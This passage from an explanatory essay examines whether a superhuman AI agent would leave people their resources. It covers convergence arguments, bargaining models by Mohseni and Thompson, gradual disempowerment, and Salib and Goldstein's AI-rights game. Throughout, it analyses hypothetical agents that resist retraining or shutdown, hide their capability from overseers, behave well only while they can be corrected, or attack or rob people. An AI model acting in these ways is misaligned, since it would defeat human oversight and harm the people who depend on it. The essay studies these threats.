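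However, the thesis concerns only what is possible. Myers and Everett point out that intelligence and good values could still go together in most actual systems, even if nothing guaranteed it, just as most professional basketball players are tall although a tall person can take up almost any occupation. Accepting the thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence in the agent, but does not by itself give a reason to expect the worst.

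Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence comes closer to giving such a reason. Resources, greater intelligence and not being switched off are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants digits of pi, one that wants paperclips and one that wants to cure malaria could all use more computing power, so all three might want the river. Bales doubts that AI systems would seek power insatiably, and gives reasons to treat this outcome as uncertain. An agent with a modest goal might stop once it had enough, and an agent could want to keep its promises more than it wanted the water.

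Agents may also have reason to protect their goals. If an agent that wants to compute digits of pi came to care about villagers instead, it would compute fewer digits, so the change would be a loss by the standard of its current goal. An agent with bad aims would therefore resist reform, but one that wanted above all to deal fairly with people would have the same kind of reason to guard against losing that aim as it grew stronger.

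### Whether better reasoning brings better values

Many philosophers have thought that reason does more than find means to our ends. Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. If he was right, an agent that understood everything would never wrongly take the river. Kant derived the moral law from reason, and *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (Risse, 2018) considers what would follow for a superintelligence if his derivation worked.

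In Risse's rough version of the argument, things have value only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who values anything must value the capacity to choose. The villagers have the same capacity as the agent. If the agent ruined them for its own purposes, it would contradict itself by destroying a capacity that it is committed to valuing in itself, and a better reasoner should notice this contradiction sooner.

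The argument's first step can be disputed. An agent that pursues digits of pi may simply be built to select whichever action produces more digits, without believing that the digits have value or that its choosing them gives them any. There would then be no value judgement from which to derive the commitment. Humans could hardly live without making such judgements, which may be why the argument seems stronger when we apply it to ourselves.

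The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to start from fewer assumptions. Every agent needs some freedom and well-being to act at all. Gewirth argued that it must therefore claim a right to them, and that consistency requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. Myers and Everett note that Mark Waser, a writer on AI, used this principle to argue that artificial agents would converge on certain moral systems under only mild constraints. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A superhuman agent may need electricity and take it without claiming that people owe it any. If it makes no such claim for itself, it can consistently reject the villagers' claim to water.

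Another defence of convergence relies on moral facts. If taking the river would be wrong whatever anyone thought, a more intelligent agent should be better at discovering that. But the agent might know this and take the river anyway. Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau, reply that moral reasons by their nature motivate any rational agent that is aware of them.

Experience with human beings makes this claim about rational agents hard to accept without qualification. A confidence trickster often understands trust and obligation very well, because he makes his living by exploiting them. A defender of the claim can reply that the trickster does not fully grasp the wrong, or that he is to that extent irrational. But this reply makes the claim true by requiring more of a rational agent than skill in planning. The town would then need to know whether its powerful neighbour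 was rational in this fuller sense, and it could not learn that from the neighbour's success at chess, mathematics or war.

Risse thinks that, if the Kantian argument worked, people would have nothing to worry about from a superintelligence and might even learn from it. Human beings evolved in small groups, and their moral judgement is still narrow. A mind without that history might treat a stranger on another continent as fairly as a neighbour. He adds that the matter is far from settled, since many able philosophers have rejected the Kantian position, and that nobody knows how it would look to a superintelligence.

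Risse also considers what might happen if reason fixes no values. Several superintelligences could be in Hobbes's state of nature, where even a peaceable party may strike first because it cannot be sure that the others are peaceable. They would then have reason to submit to a shared authority, though Risse finds it unclear whether people would benefit. Or a superintelligence might be moral in a sense he takes from Scanlon, by responding appropriately to whatever has value, and it might then respect the astounding abilities of the human brain. Risse acknowledges that animals have remarkable abilities too, and that people have seldom respected them for it. He hopes that a superintelligence would do better, and thinks that we cannot know whether it would but need not be pessimistic.

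### Correct values that do not favour people

*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay published on Oxford University Press' blog in October 2015, argues that the town would still have reason to worry even if the believers in convergence were right.

The essay first argues that a machine can reliably look after people only if it understands from the inside what it is to have goals that can fail, experiences that can hurt and relationships that can go badly. To understand these things, it must be a rational agent with conscious goals and values of its own. If Kantians are right, the values of rational agents converge. So the better suited a machine is to being our friend, the more its values would depend on the conclusions reason leads to.

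Every agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe fully, superintelligences might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value that human beings have missed. The discovery could change what they want more thoroughly than a religious conversion changes a person, because artificial agents could rewrite themselves. People tend to assume that such a God would care about them, which the essay calls illicitly anthropocentric. Superintelligences might find that people do not matter, and set them aside with regret to serve a higher purpose.

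The essay concludes that if rational superintelligences arrive at values that are not human, trying to engineer a friendly one could be worse for people than leaving the machine to its own desires. A simple agent that computes pi would never have had the idea of a higher purpose, though it might still take the river.

The essay offers no evidence that such a purpose exists, and notes only that nobody understands the universe well enough to rule one out. How much the warning should worry the town depends on which values are correct. If they are impartialist, a superintelligence that adopted them would leave the villagers enough to drink. If they call for maximizing some total, or if Agar is right that higher beings may have a higher status, the villagers' interests could be outweighed.

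A reader commenting under the essay makes a fair objection to its account of Kant. On Kant's view, the moral law is a purely formal principle that every agent has to accept, whatever it wants, and people may deserve most credit for keeping it when they want to do the opposite. Kantians therefore need not expect everyone's desires to become the same. The objection matters for the town, which needs an agent that will not take the river, whether or not the agent shares its tastes in life. A limit on how the agent may pursue its goals would be enough.

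### Bodies and shared needs

Cruz thinks Bostrom's followers worry too much because they picture intelligence as sealed off from the world. He draws on embodied cognition, a programme in psychology and philosophy that studies thinking as an activity of a whole body in its surroundings. For example, a leech needs normal feedback from water to swim. When researchers remove its nervous system from its usual setting, the cells that control swimming fire too slowly. Ship's navigators likewise think partly with instruments, trained habits and the rest of the crew.

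From this, Cruz argues that any machine with intelligence as general and adaptable as ours will need a body, or at least to perceive the world as if it had one. This will put it in the position from which human morality arose, where it has to coordinate with others, live among them and recognise that they use the same resources. These constraints come before reasoning, so a faster reasoner does not escape them. Cruz expects AI systems to differ in their values no more than human beings do, but he does not expect them to be good, since human beings often aren't.

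Cruz concedes that some well-known experiments in the field have failed to replicate, including one in which holding a pencil in the mouth was supposed to affect people's feelings, but he considers the research programme sound without them. A greater problem for his argument is that systems with little that resembles a body can do very well at demanding intellectual work. Cruz could reply that these systems are not yet intelligent in the full human sense. He may be right, but a machine could become extremely dangerous without that kind of intelligence.

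The constraints he describes also weaken as power grows. People learn to share a well because they meet the same neighbours there every day and those neighbours can object. An agent with a robot body might still have its own reservoir and an army of other machines, and so have no need to share or to heed objections. Even if its values fell within the human range, they could resemble those of the Europeans who, as Hume observed, abandoned justice in their treatment of the American Indians.

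In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome*, Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016) doubt that people and machines would have so much in common. The subtitle refers to the Jewish moneylender in Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, who demands to know why Christians despise him when he has the same senses and passions as they do and bleeds when pricked. His appeal works because his listeners also know what it is like to bleed.

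Lawrence and colleagues say that if people met intelligent creatures from another planet, it would seem natural for each side to have the same reasons to respect and tolerate the other that humans have among themselves. They question whether it is safe to assume this about artificial persons, whose nature might be so different from ours that the two groups could not share a territory peacefully.

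The river example shows how the familiar reasons could fail. A child learns not to take another's lunch partly by imagining being hungry. An agent that does not drink could imagine itself in the villagers' position and find that it would not miss the river. To get the right answer, it would also have to imagine having their thirst, which takes knowledge and willingness. A superhuman agent would have the knowledge. Shylock's speech is meant to produce the willingness by appealing to shared experiences such as bleeding, and it may not work on an agent that has never had them.

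Being different need not lead to conflict, though. Conflict depends on whether both parties want the same place or thing. Two farmers with identical needs may fight over one spring, while an agent that runs on sunlight and dislikes damp could settle in a desert that nobody else wants. Data centres today need land, electricity and often water, all of which people want too. Relying too heavily on human examples could also mislead us in either direction. Risse has warned elsewhere that people sometimes carelessly apply ethical ideas made for embodied, mortal and social creatures to systems made of code.

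### Fairness when nobody can retaliate

Economists have used two simple games to measure how people treat those who cannot retaliate. In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse.

A generous offer in the ultimatum game may be merely prudent. Suppose responders refuse half of all offers of 20 per cent and a tenth of all offers of 40 per cent. A proposer who offers 20 can expect to keep 40 per cent of the money (half of 80), while one who offers 40 can expect to keep 54 (nine-tenths of 60). Someone who cared only about money would therefore make the larger offer. The dictator game removes that motive because the recipient cannot refuse, so what people give there is better evidence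 of how they act without fear.

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent on average, and responders turned down about 16 per cent of offers. *Dictator Games* (Christoph Engel, 2011) combined 616 versions of the dictator game. Dictators gave about 28 per cent on average. More than a third gave nothing, about one in six gave half, and about one in twenty gave everything.

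These averages suggest that people give roughly 70 per cent as much without the threat as with it. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments with different players and stakes, but it counts against the view that people are fair only from fear. Still, a recipient would have a better than one in three chance of meeting a dictator who gives nothing. The inactive recipient in Vanderschraaf's game of providers and recipients is in this position, and the providers' fear of other members protects her.

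Giving also depends on how the experimenter presents the choice. When the economist John List allowed dictators to take money from the other player as well as give it, far fewer of them gave anything. Perhaps many people give in the standard game because keeping everything looks mean, and it looks less mean when they could also have taken the other player's money. The agent's choice about the river is closer to List's version, since the agent could take what the villagers already have.

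In *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans*, Mei, Xie, Yuan and Jackson (2024) had versions of ChatGPT play both of these games, along with games of trust and cooperation, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. Where the chatbots differed from the typical person, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. They acted roughly as if maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's. An agent following that rule would leave the river alone whenever the villagers would lose more than the agent gained, even if they were helpless.

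These were early models, and the result is weak evidence of how an agent with real power would behave. A chatbot told that it has 100 dollars to divide has no actual money and loses nothing by giving it away. Its training text also includes many discussions of these games and of what decent people do in them. A better test would use an agent that was actually pursuing a goal, let it gain by shortchanging a partner, and vary only whether the partner could retaliate. If the agent offered less when the partner could not retaliate, that would show that its earlier fairness had been at least partly prudence.

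Myers and Everett report growing evidence that, among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to companies' safety training, so it is weaker support than it may seem for the idea that better reasoning brings better values. A highly capable model that never had this training, or had it removed, does not show the same agreement. The correlation could therefore disappear if competition led companies to spend less on safety.

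They also worry that people will draw the wrong lesson from it. Psychologists have found that people's impressions of someone's character affect how capable they think that person is, and people readily apply social expectations to machines. If the agent had run the town's hospital brilliantly for ten years, the villagers might come to think it was good when they had only seen that it was competent. They could be right to trust it for now, but the reason would no longer hold if its makers changed how they trained it.

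### What an agent's conduct under test can show

Testers could also give an agent a task with fixed limits, let it use real tools, and see whether it kept to the limits. A breach would be a reason for caution, since an agent that ignores its instructions in a small matter may ignore them in a large one. But a breach alone would not show that the agent was unjust.

An agent can exceed its authority without doing anyone an injustice, for example by leaving its assigned task to warn a village about a failing dam. It can also wrong a whole town while acting within its authority, if its owner tells it to take the town's river. The setting of a test also matters, because how an agent behaves when testers ask it to attack a computer network is weak evidence of how it would run a reservoir.

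Good results would also be hard to interpret. An agent that stayed within its task may have respected the limits, tried to break them and failed, or never thought of breaking them. Even an agent that always kept to its limits would have done so while people could retrain it or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues' point about weak agents applies here, because an agent with hostile goals would have most reason to behave well during that period.

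The same doubt arises about an agent with no hidden plan. A junior official who has never taken a bribe may never have been offered one worth taking, and he may not know what he would do as a minister. Twenty years of honest dealing with the town would count for more if the agent had sometimes been able to cheat profitably without being caught, and had not done so. If it had needed the town's engineers throughout, we would expect the same honesty from a fair agent and a merely prudent one.

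## Whether people would keep anything a superhuman agent needs

An agent that cared nothing for fairness might still leave the town its river if it needed the town's engineers, but only for as long as it needed them. Many economists are hopeful that the need would last, because two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Others warn that people's work could stop being needed, as horses' work did once people had tractors.

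### Trade with a party that is better at everything

The hopeful argument goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who saw that trade depends on what each side gives up to make a thing, not on who makes it faster. Suppose that in a day the agent can make 100 computer chips or carry out 50 repairs, while the whole town can make 1 chip or carry out 10 repairs. The agent is better at both, but it gives up 2 chips for each repair, while the town gives up only a tenth of a chip. Economists therefore say the town has a *comparative advantage* in repairs.

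If the agent needs ten repairs and does them itself, it gives up the 20 chips it could have made in that time. If it gives the town 10 chips to do them instead, it ends up 10 chips better off. The town ends up 9 chips better off, because it could have made only 1 chip that day. The agent would still gain from the bargain if it became a thousand times faster at both tasks, because each repair it did itself would still mean making 2 fewer chips.

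However, earning more chips may not be enough to keep people fed. Suppose the townspeople grow their food on fields that they rent for 5 chips a day. Once the agent is a thousand times faster, it might want those fields for data centres and offer thousands of chips for them. The town can still earn at most 20 chips for a day's repairs, since the agent would rather do the work itself than pay more. Anyone who owned a field could live well on the rent, but people who depended on income from their work would go hungry.

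In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns that wages could fall that low if machines can replace workers in every task. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares workers to horses. People still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Comparative advantage likewise does not guarantee that everyone who wants a job will have one, or that the jobs will pay enough.

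In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is less gloomy about wages. He assumes that machines can do any human work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He concludes that machines will eventually do at least part of all "bottleneck" work, which is work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. If only people did one of these tasks, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using machines became profitable. Ricardo's principle does not prevent this, because a trading partner that is vastly larger than the other may do best to produce both goods.

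People would still earn something, because every hour they worked would free some computing power for other uses. Their wage could not exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before such machines existed, but his model of production leaves out land, so the higher wages in it might not be enough to buy food. He also finds that labour's share of income would fall towards zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Ten billion brains would then supply about one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total.

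Ricardo's principle also assumes that both sides keep what they own until they agree to sell it. Suppose seizing the town's river would save the agent 30 chips a day in cooling, and guarding it against the townspeople would use 5. Once they had left, the agent would also lose the 10 chips a day it gained from their repairs, but it would still have a net gain of 15 a day. Comparative advantage therefore gives the agent a reason to trade with the town rather than ignore it, but no reason to trade with the town rather than rob it.

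### How a bargain divides the gains

Even if the agent prefers to trade, the two sides have to agree on an exchange rate. In the example, both would benefit from any rate between a tenth of a chip and 2 chips per repair. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a general solution to such problems. His solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without an agreement.

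Suppose people and the agent can produce 100 together. Let P and A be what people and the agent receive, and d<sub>P</sub> and d<sub>A</sub> what each could make alone. Nash's solution maximises (P − d<sub>P</sub>)(A − d<sub>A</sub>), where P + A = 100. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each side gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus:

P = d<sub>P</sub> + (100 − d<sub>P</sub> − d<sub>A</sub>)/2.

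| People alone | Agent alone | Surplus from cooperating | People receive | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The joint product is 100 in every row, and nobody cheats or uses force. People receive less as the agent becomes able to do more without them and they can do less without it.

The equal split assumes that both sides bargain equally well. An agent that could wait longer, or commit itself more firmly to an offer, might take nine-tenths of the surplus. People in the top row would then get 15 instead of 35. Suppose also that they made 30 before the agent existed, and can now make only 10 alone because it has bought the best land and most of the electricity. They would accept 15 because it is more than 10, but they would have been better off if the agent had never existed. This result would violate Gauthier's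 principle against worsening others' situation, though the agent may have no reason to accept that principle.

### How much the agent would have to depend on people

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) centers on the gap between what people had before and what they can now get without an agreement. It examines the hope that people and AI systems will go on benefiting each other whatever the systems care about. Some people with this hope think AI will always need people. The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that most people might keep well-paid jobs because the amount of AI is limited, though he makes an exception for the case where AI could use the energy that keeps people alive. Others, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think AI will stay subordinate because people set its goals.

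Mohseni asks when an agent that cares nothing for people would accept a bargain that left them better off than before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the agent could still produce without them. If it gives people a share x of all resources in return for their help, its output is proportional to 1 − x. If it keeps everything and does without them, its output is proportional to θ. It therefore gains from the bargain only if

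1 − x > θ, or x < 1 − θ.

Let x<sub>h</sub> be the share that would leave people exactly as well off as before. A bargain can benefit both sides only if x<sub>h</sub> is less than 1 − θ. The share must also be large enough to keep people working. The agent's overall capability does not affect the condition, because it multiplies the agent's output equally with and without people. So a hugely capable agent could still be a good partner if it depended on people enough.

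Economic growth also helps. In Mohseni's model, if AI makes the resources people hold three times as productive, people need only a third of those resources to live as well as before, and a good bargain remains possible until the agent can do two-thirds of its work without people. If the resources become ten times as productive, the limit rises to nine-tenths. But a fully independent agent that does not care about people and has nothing to fear from them loses by giving them anything.

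People may not get a bargain that benefits them even when one is possible. An agent with enough bargaining power gives people only what it takes to keep them working, or what they could get without an agreement if that is more. Mohseni describes an illustrative scenario in which the agent's independence and bargaining power grow together. People fall below their former standard of living when the agent can do only about a third of its work without them, although a good bargain remains possible until it can do two-thirds. He chose the scenario to show how these forces interact, so it does not predict when this would happen.

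Competition between agents would raise people's share, but only up to what their help is worth. In the middle row of the table, even if rival agents bid until people received the whole gain from their help, people would get only 5 out of 100. People would also compete with one another. If the agent can buy the same help from several groups, each has a reason to undercut the others until it earns no more than it could without a deal. Billions of willing workers may therefore have far less leverage than a company that is the only maker of an essential chip. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the agent needs and stays above its former standard until the agent is 92 per cent independent. Everyone else comes to rely on the agent's goodwill much earlier, and whether they benefit from that group's leverage depends on how the group uses it.

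People might also threaten to damage the agent, for instance by cutting its power lines. The threat could protect them even if the agent needed nothing they made, and it would preserve a little of the mutual vulnerability on Rawls's list. But how much the damage matters to the agent depends on its size relative to the agent's output. A loss of 20 is serious when the agent makes 100 and trivial when it makes a million. Mohseni does not count this arrangement as mutually beneficial, since the agent would do better without people.

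He concludes that once people have lost both kinds of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the agent cares about them. How much it has to care depends on how much it could do with their resources. If its appetite for resources has no limit, the care required approaches complete devotion. Caring agents may also lose ground to uncaring ones. Suppose caring agents give up a tenth of their resources to people, while uncaring agents keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch an uncaring agent one time in five and take 40 per cent of what it has, its expected penalty is 8 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent it saves, so uncaring agents still spread.

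Mohseni assumes that agents become more independent as they become more capable. He allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, so agents might continue to depend on them. He also grants that an agent with no need of people might leave them alone if it could get everything it wanted elsewhere. The mutually beneficial relationship would end, but people would be no worse off than before. His darker conclusion therefore holds only if the agent wants the land, energy or materials people use.

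### Why a strong agent might take less than it could

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson starts from an agent that wants these things but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. His agent gives no weight to human welfare and wants as much zinc as possible to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If people can punish theft, and doing so harms them less than the theft does, the agent buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the agent is too strong for anyone to punish.

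If several such agents control different territories, people can move to the one that takes least. Suppose the local agent could seize 100 at once but would then get only 10 a round, because many people had left. If it took a moderate amount instead, it would get 40 every round. With the discount factor δ again standing for how much it values the next round, moderation pays if

40/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

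which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. A reasonably patient agent would therefore hold back even though nobody could punish it. The argument works best for people who can take their wealth with them. Engineers can move with their skills, but a town cannot move its river.

If one agent controlled everything, people would have nowhere to go. Thompson thinks it might still hold back, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson gave in his work on autocrats. A ruler who expects to keep taking from the same people has an interest in how much they produce, and people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Taking too much would therefore still reduce the agent's income, because people would work less rather than leave. Thompson expects a digital agent to be patient, since it might last indefinitely. He warns that engineers who made agents short-sighted, hoping to make them safer, might make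 them more likely to plunder.

Thompson's bleakest case is an agent that will deal with people only once and so has no reason to care what they produce later. People could respond by producing only enough to live on unless the agent paid in advance, since it cannot steal what they have not yet made. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Suppose a delivery of zinc from a town is worth 10 to the agent, and ignoring the town and spending its time elsewhere is worth 6. If the agent values a later delivery at a fraction β of an immediate one, it pays in advance when 10β ≥ 6, or β ≥ 0.6.

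### What the disagreement turns on

Mohseni and Thompson disagree partly because they use different standards of success. Mohseni compares people's lives with those they had before AI, while Thompson compares them with total plunder. By Thompson's standard, an agent that takes tribute forever and gives nothing back avoids catastrophe. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, where an owner who wanted a long stream of output might give the slaves food, healthcare and education. Both could therefore be right about a future that few people would call just, in which people were alive and useful but much worse off than before AI.

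The two also make different assumptions about the agent's needs. Once punishment fails, each of Thompson's protections requires the agent to do better with people's output than without it. Suppose the agent could seize the mine, drive people out, and extract 60 a round with its own machines, while moderation still brought it only 40. It would then get more by seizure in every round, and greater patience would only increase its reason to seize. Payment in advance would fail in a similar way if the agent's time were worth 10 or more elsewhere, because β would have to be at least 1 and even a very patient agent would not pay.

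Thompson defends his assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. The agent's processing power might be better used on interstellar engineering than on mining, so it could leave the mining to people. This is plausible while its machines are scarce. But, as in the example of the fields, people may add to the agent's output while using land and energy that it could put to better use. If an agent needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, Thompson suggests that they might pay it to stop. They could do this only if they had something it wanted.

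Mohseni's argument is therefore stronger for an agent that can replace everything people do. Thompson's may describe a long period before such an agent exists, when people's work is still worth more to the agent of that time than the resources they use.

### Institutions that needed people

People could also lose their leverage without any single agent overpowering them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. If machines do these jobs, rulers lose much of their reason to keep the public content.

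Their closest historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes. A government that does not depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison suggests only a tendency. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can sometimes outlast the needs that helped to create them.

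Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that does not, and an army may face the same pressure from its rivals. People might grow richer at first while their influence declined. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land and energy in an economy that mostly served machines. Redistribution by the state would not fully solve the problem, because people would rely on payments from a government that depended less on them.

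This matters even if only an agent's makers can owe justice. The town can hold a company to account in court only if the state will enforce the judgment. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies and little from the town might be reluctant to enforce it, even if no law had changed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to resist losing influence, and the resulting conflict to slow, redirect or reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop it, and they answer that companies could use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. The objection still has force, since people have often organised against changes that threatened their livelihoods. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so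 resistance would have its best chance early, while workers are still needed but many people might not yet see much to resist.

### What would settle the question

Economists can watch labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues report that in the United States it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through many waves of automation. If the share held steady while machines took over most existing tasks, that would suggest people were finding new work that machines still needed them to do. A long decline towards zero would support Restrepo's view.

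Wages are a less reliable sign. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes how wages can rise as automation spreads, because labour is still scarce relative to machines, and then fall sharply once it no longer is. Several years of rising wages would therefore not show that people will stay necessary.

Labour's share can also mislead, because it measures what people earn rather than what would happen without them. The technicians who keep a data centre running may earn a tiny part of its revenue and still be able to stop it by staying at home. And a law that required a human signature on every decision could keep people in paid work that no machine needed. Stoppages would give more direct evidence. If the technicians at a chip factory went on strike and output collapsed within a week, the factory would still depend on them. If robots could mine the metals, make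 the chips, run the power stations and repair one another for years without help, θ would be close to 1.

If people controlled the supply of chips and electricity, they might still be able to hinder the agent after it stopped needing their labour. Investigators would need to know who could cut off the supply, whether the agent could get it elsewhere, and how much a cutoff would hurt the people who imposed it. If a town's hospital and water pumps ran on the same agent, for example, the townspeople might be able to cut its power but be afraid to do so.

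Prices could provide evidence on whether Mohseni or Thompson is right. If AI companies regularly outbid farms and households for land, water and power while paying less and less for human work, an agent with similar needs would have growing reason to take people's resources rather than a share of what they produce. If human work kept its value relative to those resources, Thompson's ruler, who takes a moderate share, would be a more plausible model.

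Mohseni shows that if people would stop any agent they found to be highly capable, even an agent that cared about them could have reason to hide its ability. He therefore recommends tracking how much AI depends on people, as well as what it can do. An agent could also disguise its independence by continuing to buy parts it could make itself, but a mine or a chip factory is harder to hide than a skill. A party that is growing stronger also has trouble convincing others that it will keep today's terms. If people want terms that will still hold when the agent no longer needs them, they have the most power to secure those terms while they can still stop its growth.

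## Legal and institutional safeguards

A town that wanted to keep its river could sign a contract with the agent or ask the state for a statute. Either would protect the town only while somebody could enforce it, or while the agent gained more by keeping the terms than by breaking them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the right laws could give an agent this incentive to comply. They propose giving AI systems certain legal rights, chiefly because they think this would make people safer.

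### A game between people and AI systems

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may retrain or delete it, and the police and courts would take the owner's side if it resisted. Salib and Goldstein consider a system that has some goals of its own, can plan strategically, and is roughly as capable as people. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one that shares 80 per cent, so the owner has reason to replace it. The system can foresee that the owner may try to replace it and that governments would help, and may conclude that it will be safe only if it disables people in general.

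Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI system's payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

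Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Together they get 2,000 when they could have had 6,000.

Salib and Goldstein model humanity as one player and AI as another, and assume that whoever strikes first has a large advantage. If the payoff from a surprise attack were below 3,000, neither side would gain by attacking while the other was peaceful. They accept that other games might describe the situation, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

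Threatening the system with punishment would not help much. Criminal law deters people by threatening to make them worse off, but a system that already expects its owner to delete it has little to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that would give the system something to lose.

### Why a right against cruelty is not enough

One kind of right for AI could be modeled on animal welfare laws. It might forbid owners to delete a system needlessly or change its goals without its consent, but still let them make it work all day on tasks it did not care about. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient system with this right would get 1,500, and the people exploiting it would get 3,500. The system would obey because it would get only 1,000 from a war. People would keep exploiting it, since they would get only 3,000 if they left it alone.

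Under this arrangement, people would be safe only as long as they kept exploiting the system. If they became kinder and let it pursue its own goals, it would gain more by attacking them (5,000) than by not attacking (3,000).

The arrangement is also fragile. The law in effect transfers an amount t from people to the system. The system obeys only if t is more than 1,000. People prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if 5,000 − t is more than 3,000, so t must be less than 2,000. Any t between 1,000 and 2,000 will keep the peace. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, t would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999. The original game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no transfer of this kind could solve it.

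The system would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, because every improvement in its treatment requires people to give something up. This doubt would grow if AI were becoming more powerful. People might then prefer to strike while they could still win, much as Thucydides thought Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athens.

### How repeated trade changes the game

Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from a voluntary exchange. Suppose an AI system offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, this is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A court can make the cheat pay what it promised, plus some of the costs of the lawsuit. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, each side then gets 2 if only one cheats, so both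 do better by keeping the bargain.

A contract never to attack each other would not be enough to protect the two sides. Courts can enforce small contracts because the courts still exist after a breach. If one side broke this contract and won, no court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody would be left to bring it.

A successful attack brings 5,000 and a single exchange only 3, but an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if trade can last that long, both sides have more to gain from it than from war.

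The system's contracts are worthless unless it can keep what it earns and sue anyone who damages it or its property. Salib and Goldstein therefore add property rights and the right to sue for injury. They cite early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it arrested. Foreigners could not recover what those merchants owed them, and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

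The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but this is true only of a very patient party. With the discount factor δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For a less patient party, no number of exchanges is enough. The patience required over a year depends on how often they trade. If they trade once a day, each side must value a gain next year at at least about 80 per cent of the same gain today, and if they trade once a month, at over 99 per cent.

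Even two patient parties might fight. Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by continuing to trade. Let V be what each side would get from lasting trade, and q the probability it assigns to an attack by the other. If each must choose at the start, trade is better only if

(1 − q)V > 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q),

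which simplifies to

q < (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000).

When V is 5,001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack makes attacking the better choice. When V is 6,000, each side can tolerate up to a one-half chance of attack, and at 10,000, up to five-sixths. So trade can survive serious distrust only if it is worth much more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein think law could also reduce the distrust, since granting the rights publicly would show that people intended to trade.

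Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence among human beings. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they concern groups of human beings, none of which was becoming able to do without human labour.

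### Whether the courts could bind the stronger party

Salib and Goldstein's proposal protects mutual need by giving each side more to gain from the other. It also makes the agent answerable, because an agent with a bank account can pay damages if a town sues it for polluting a river. Human courts would enforce both sides' rights.

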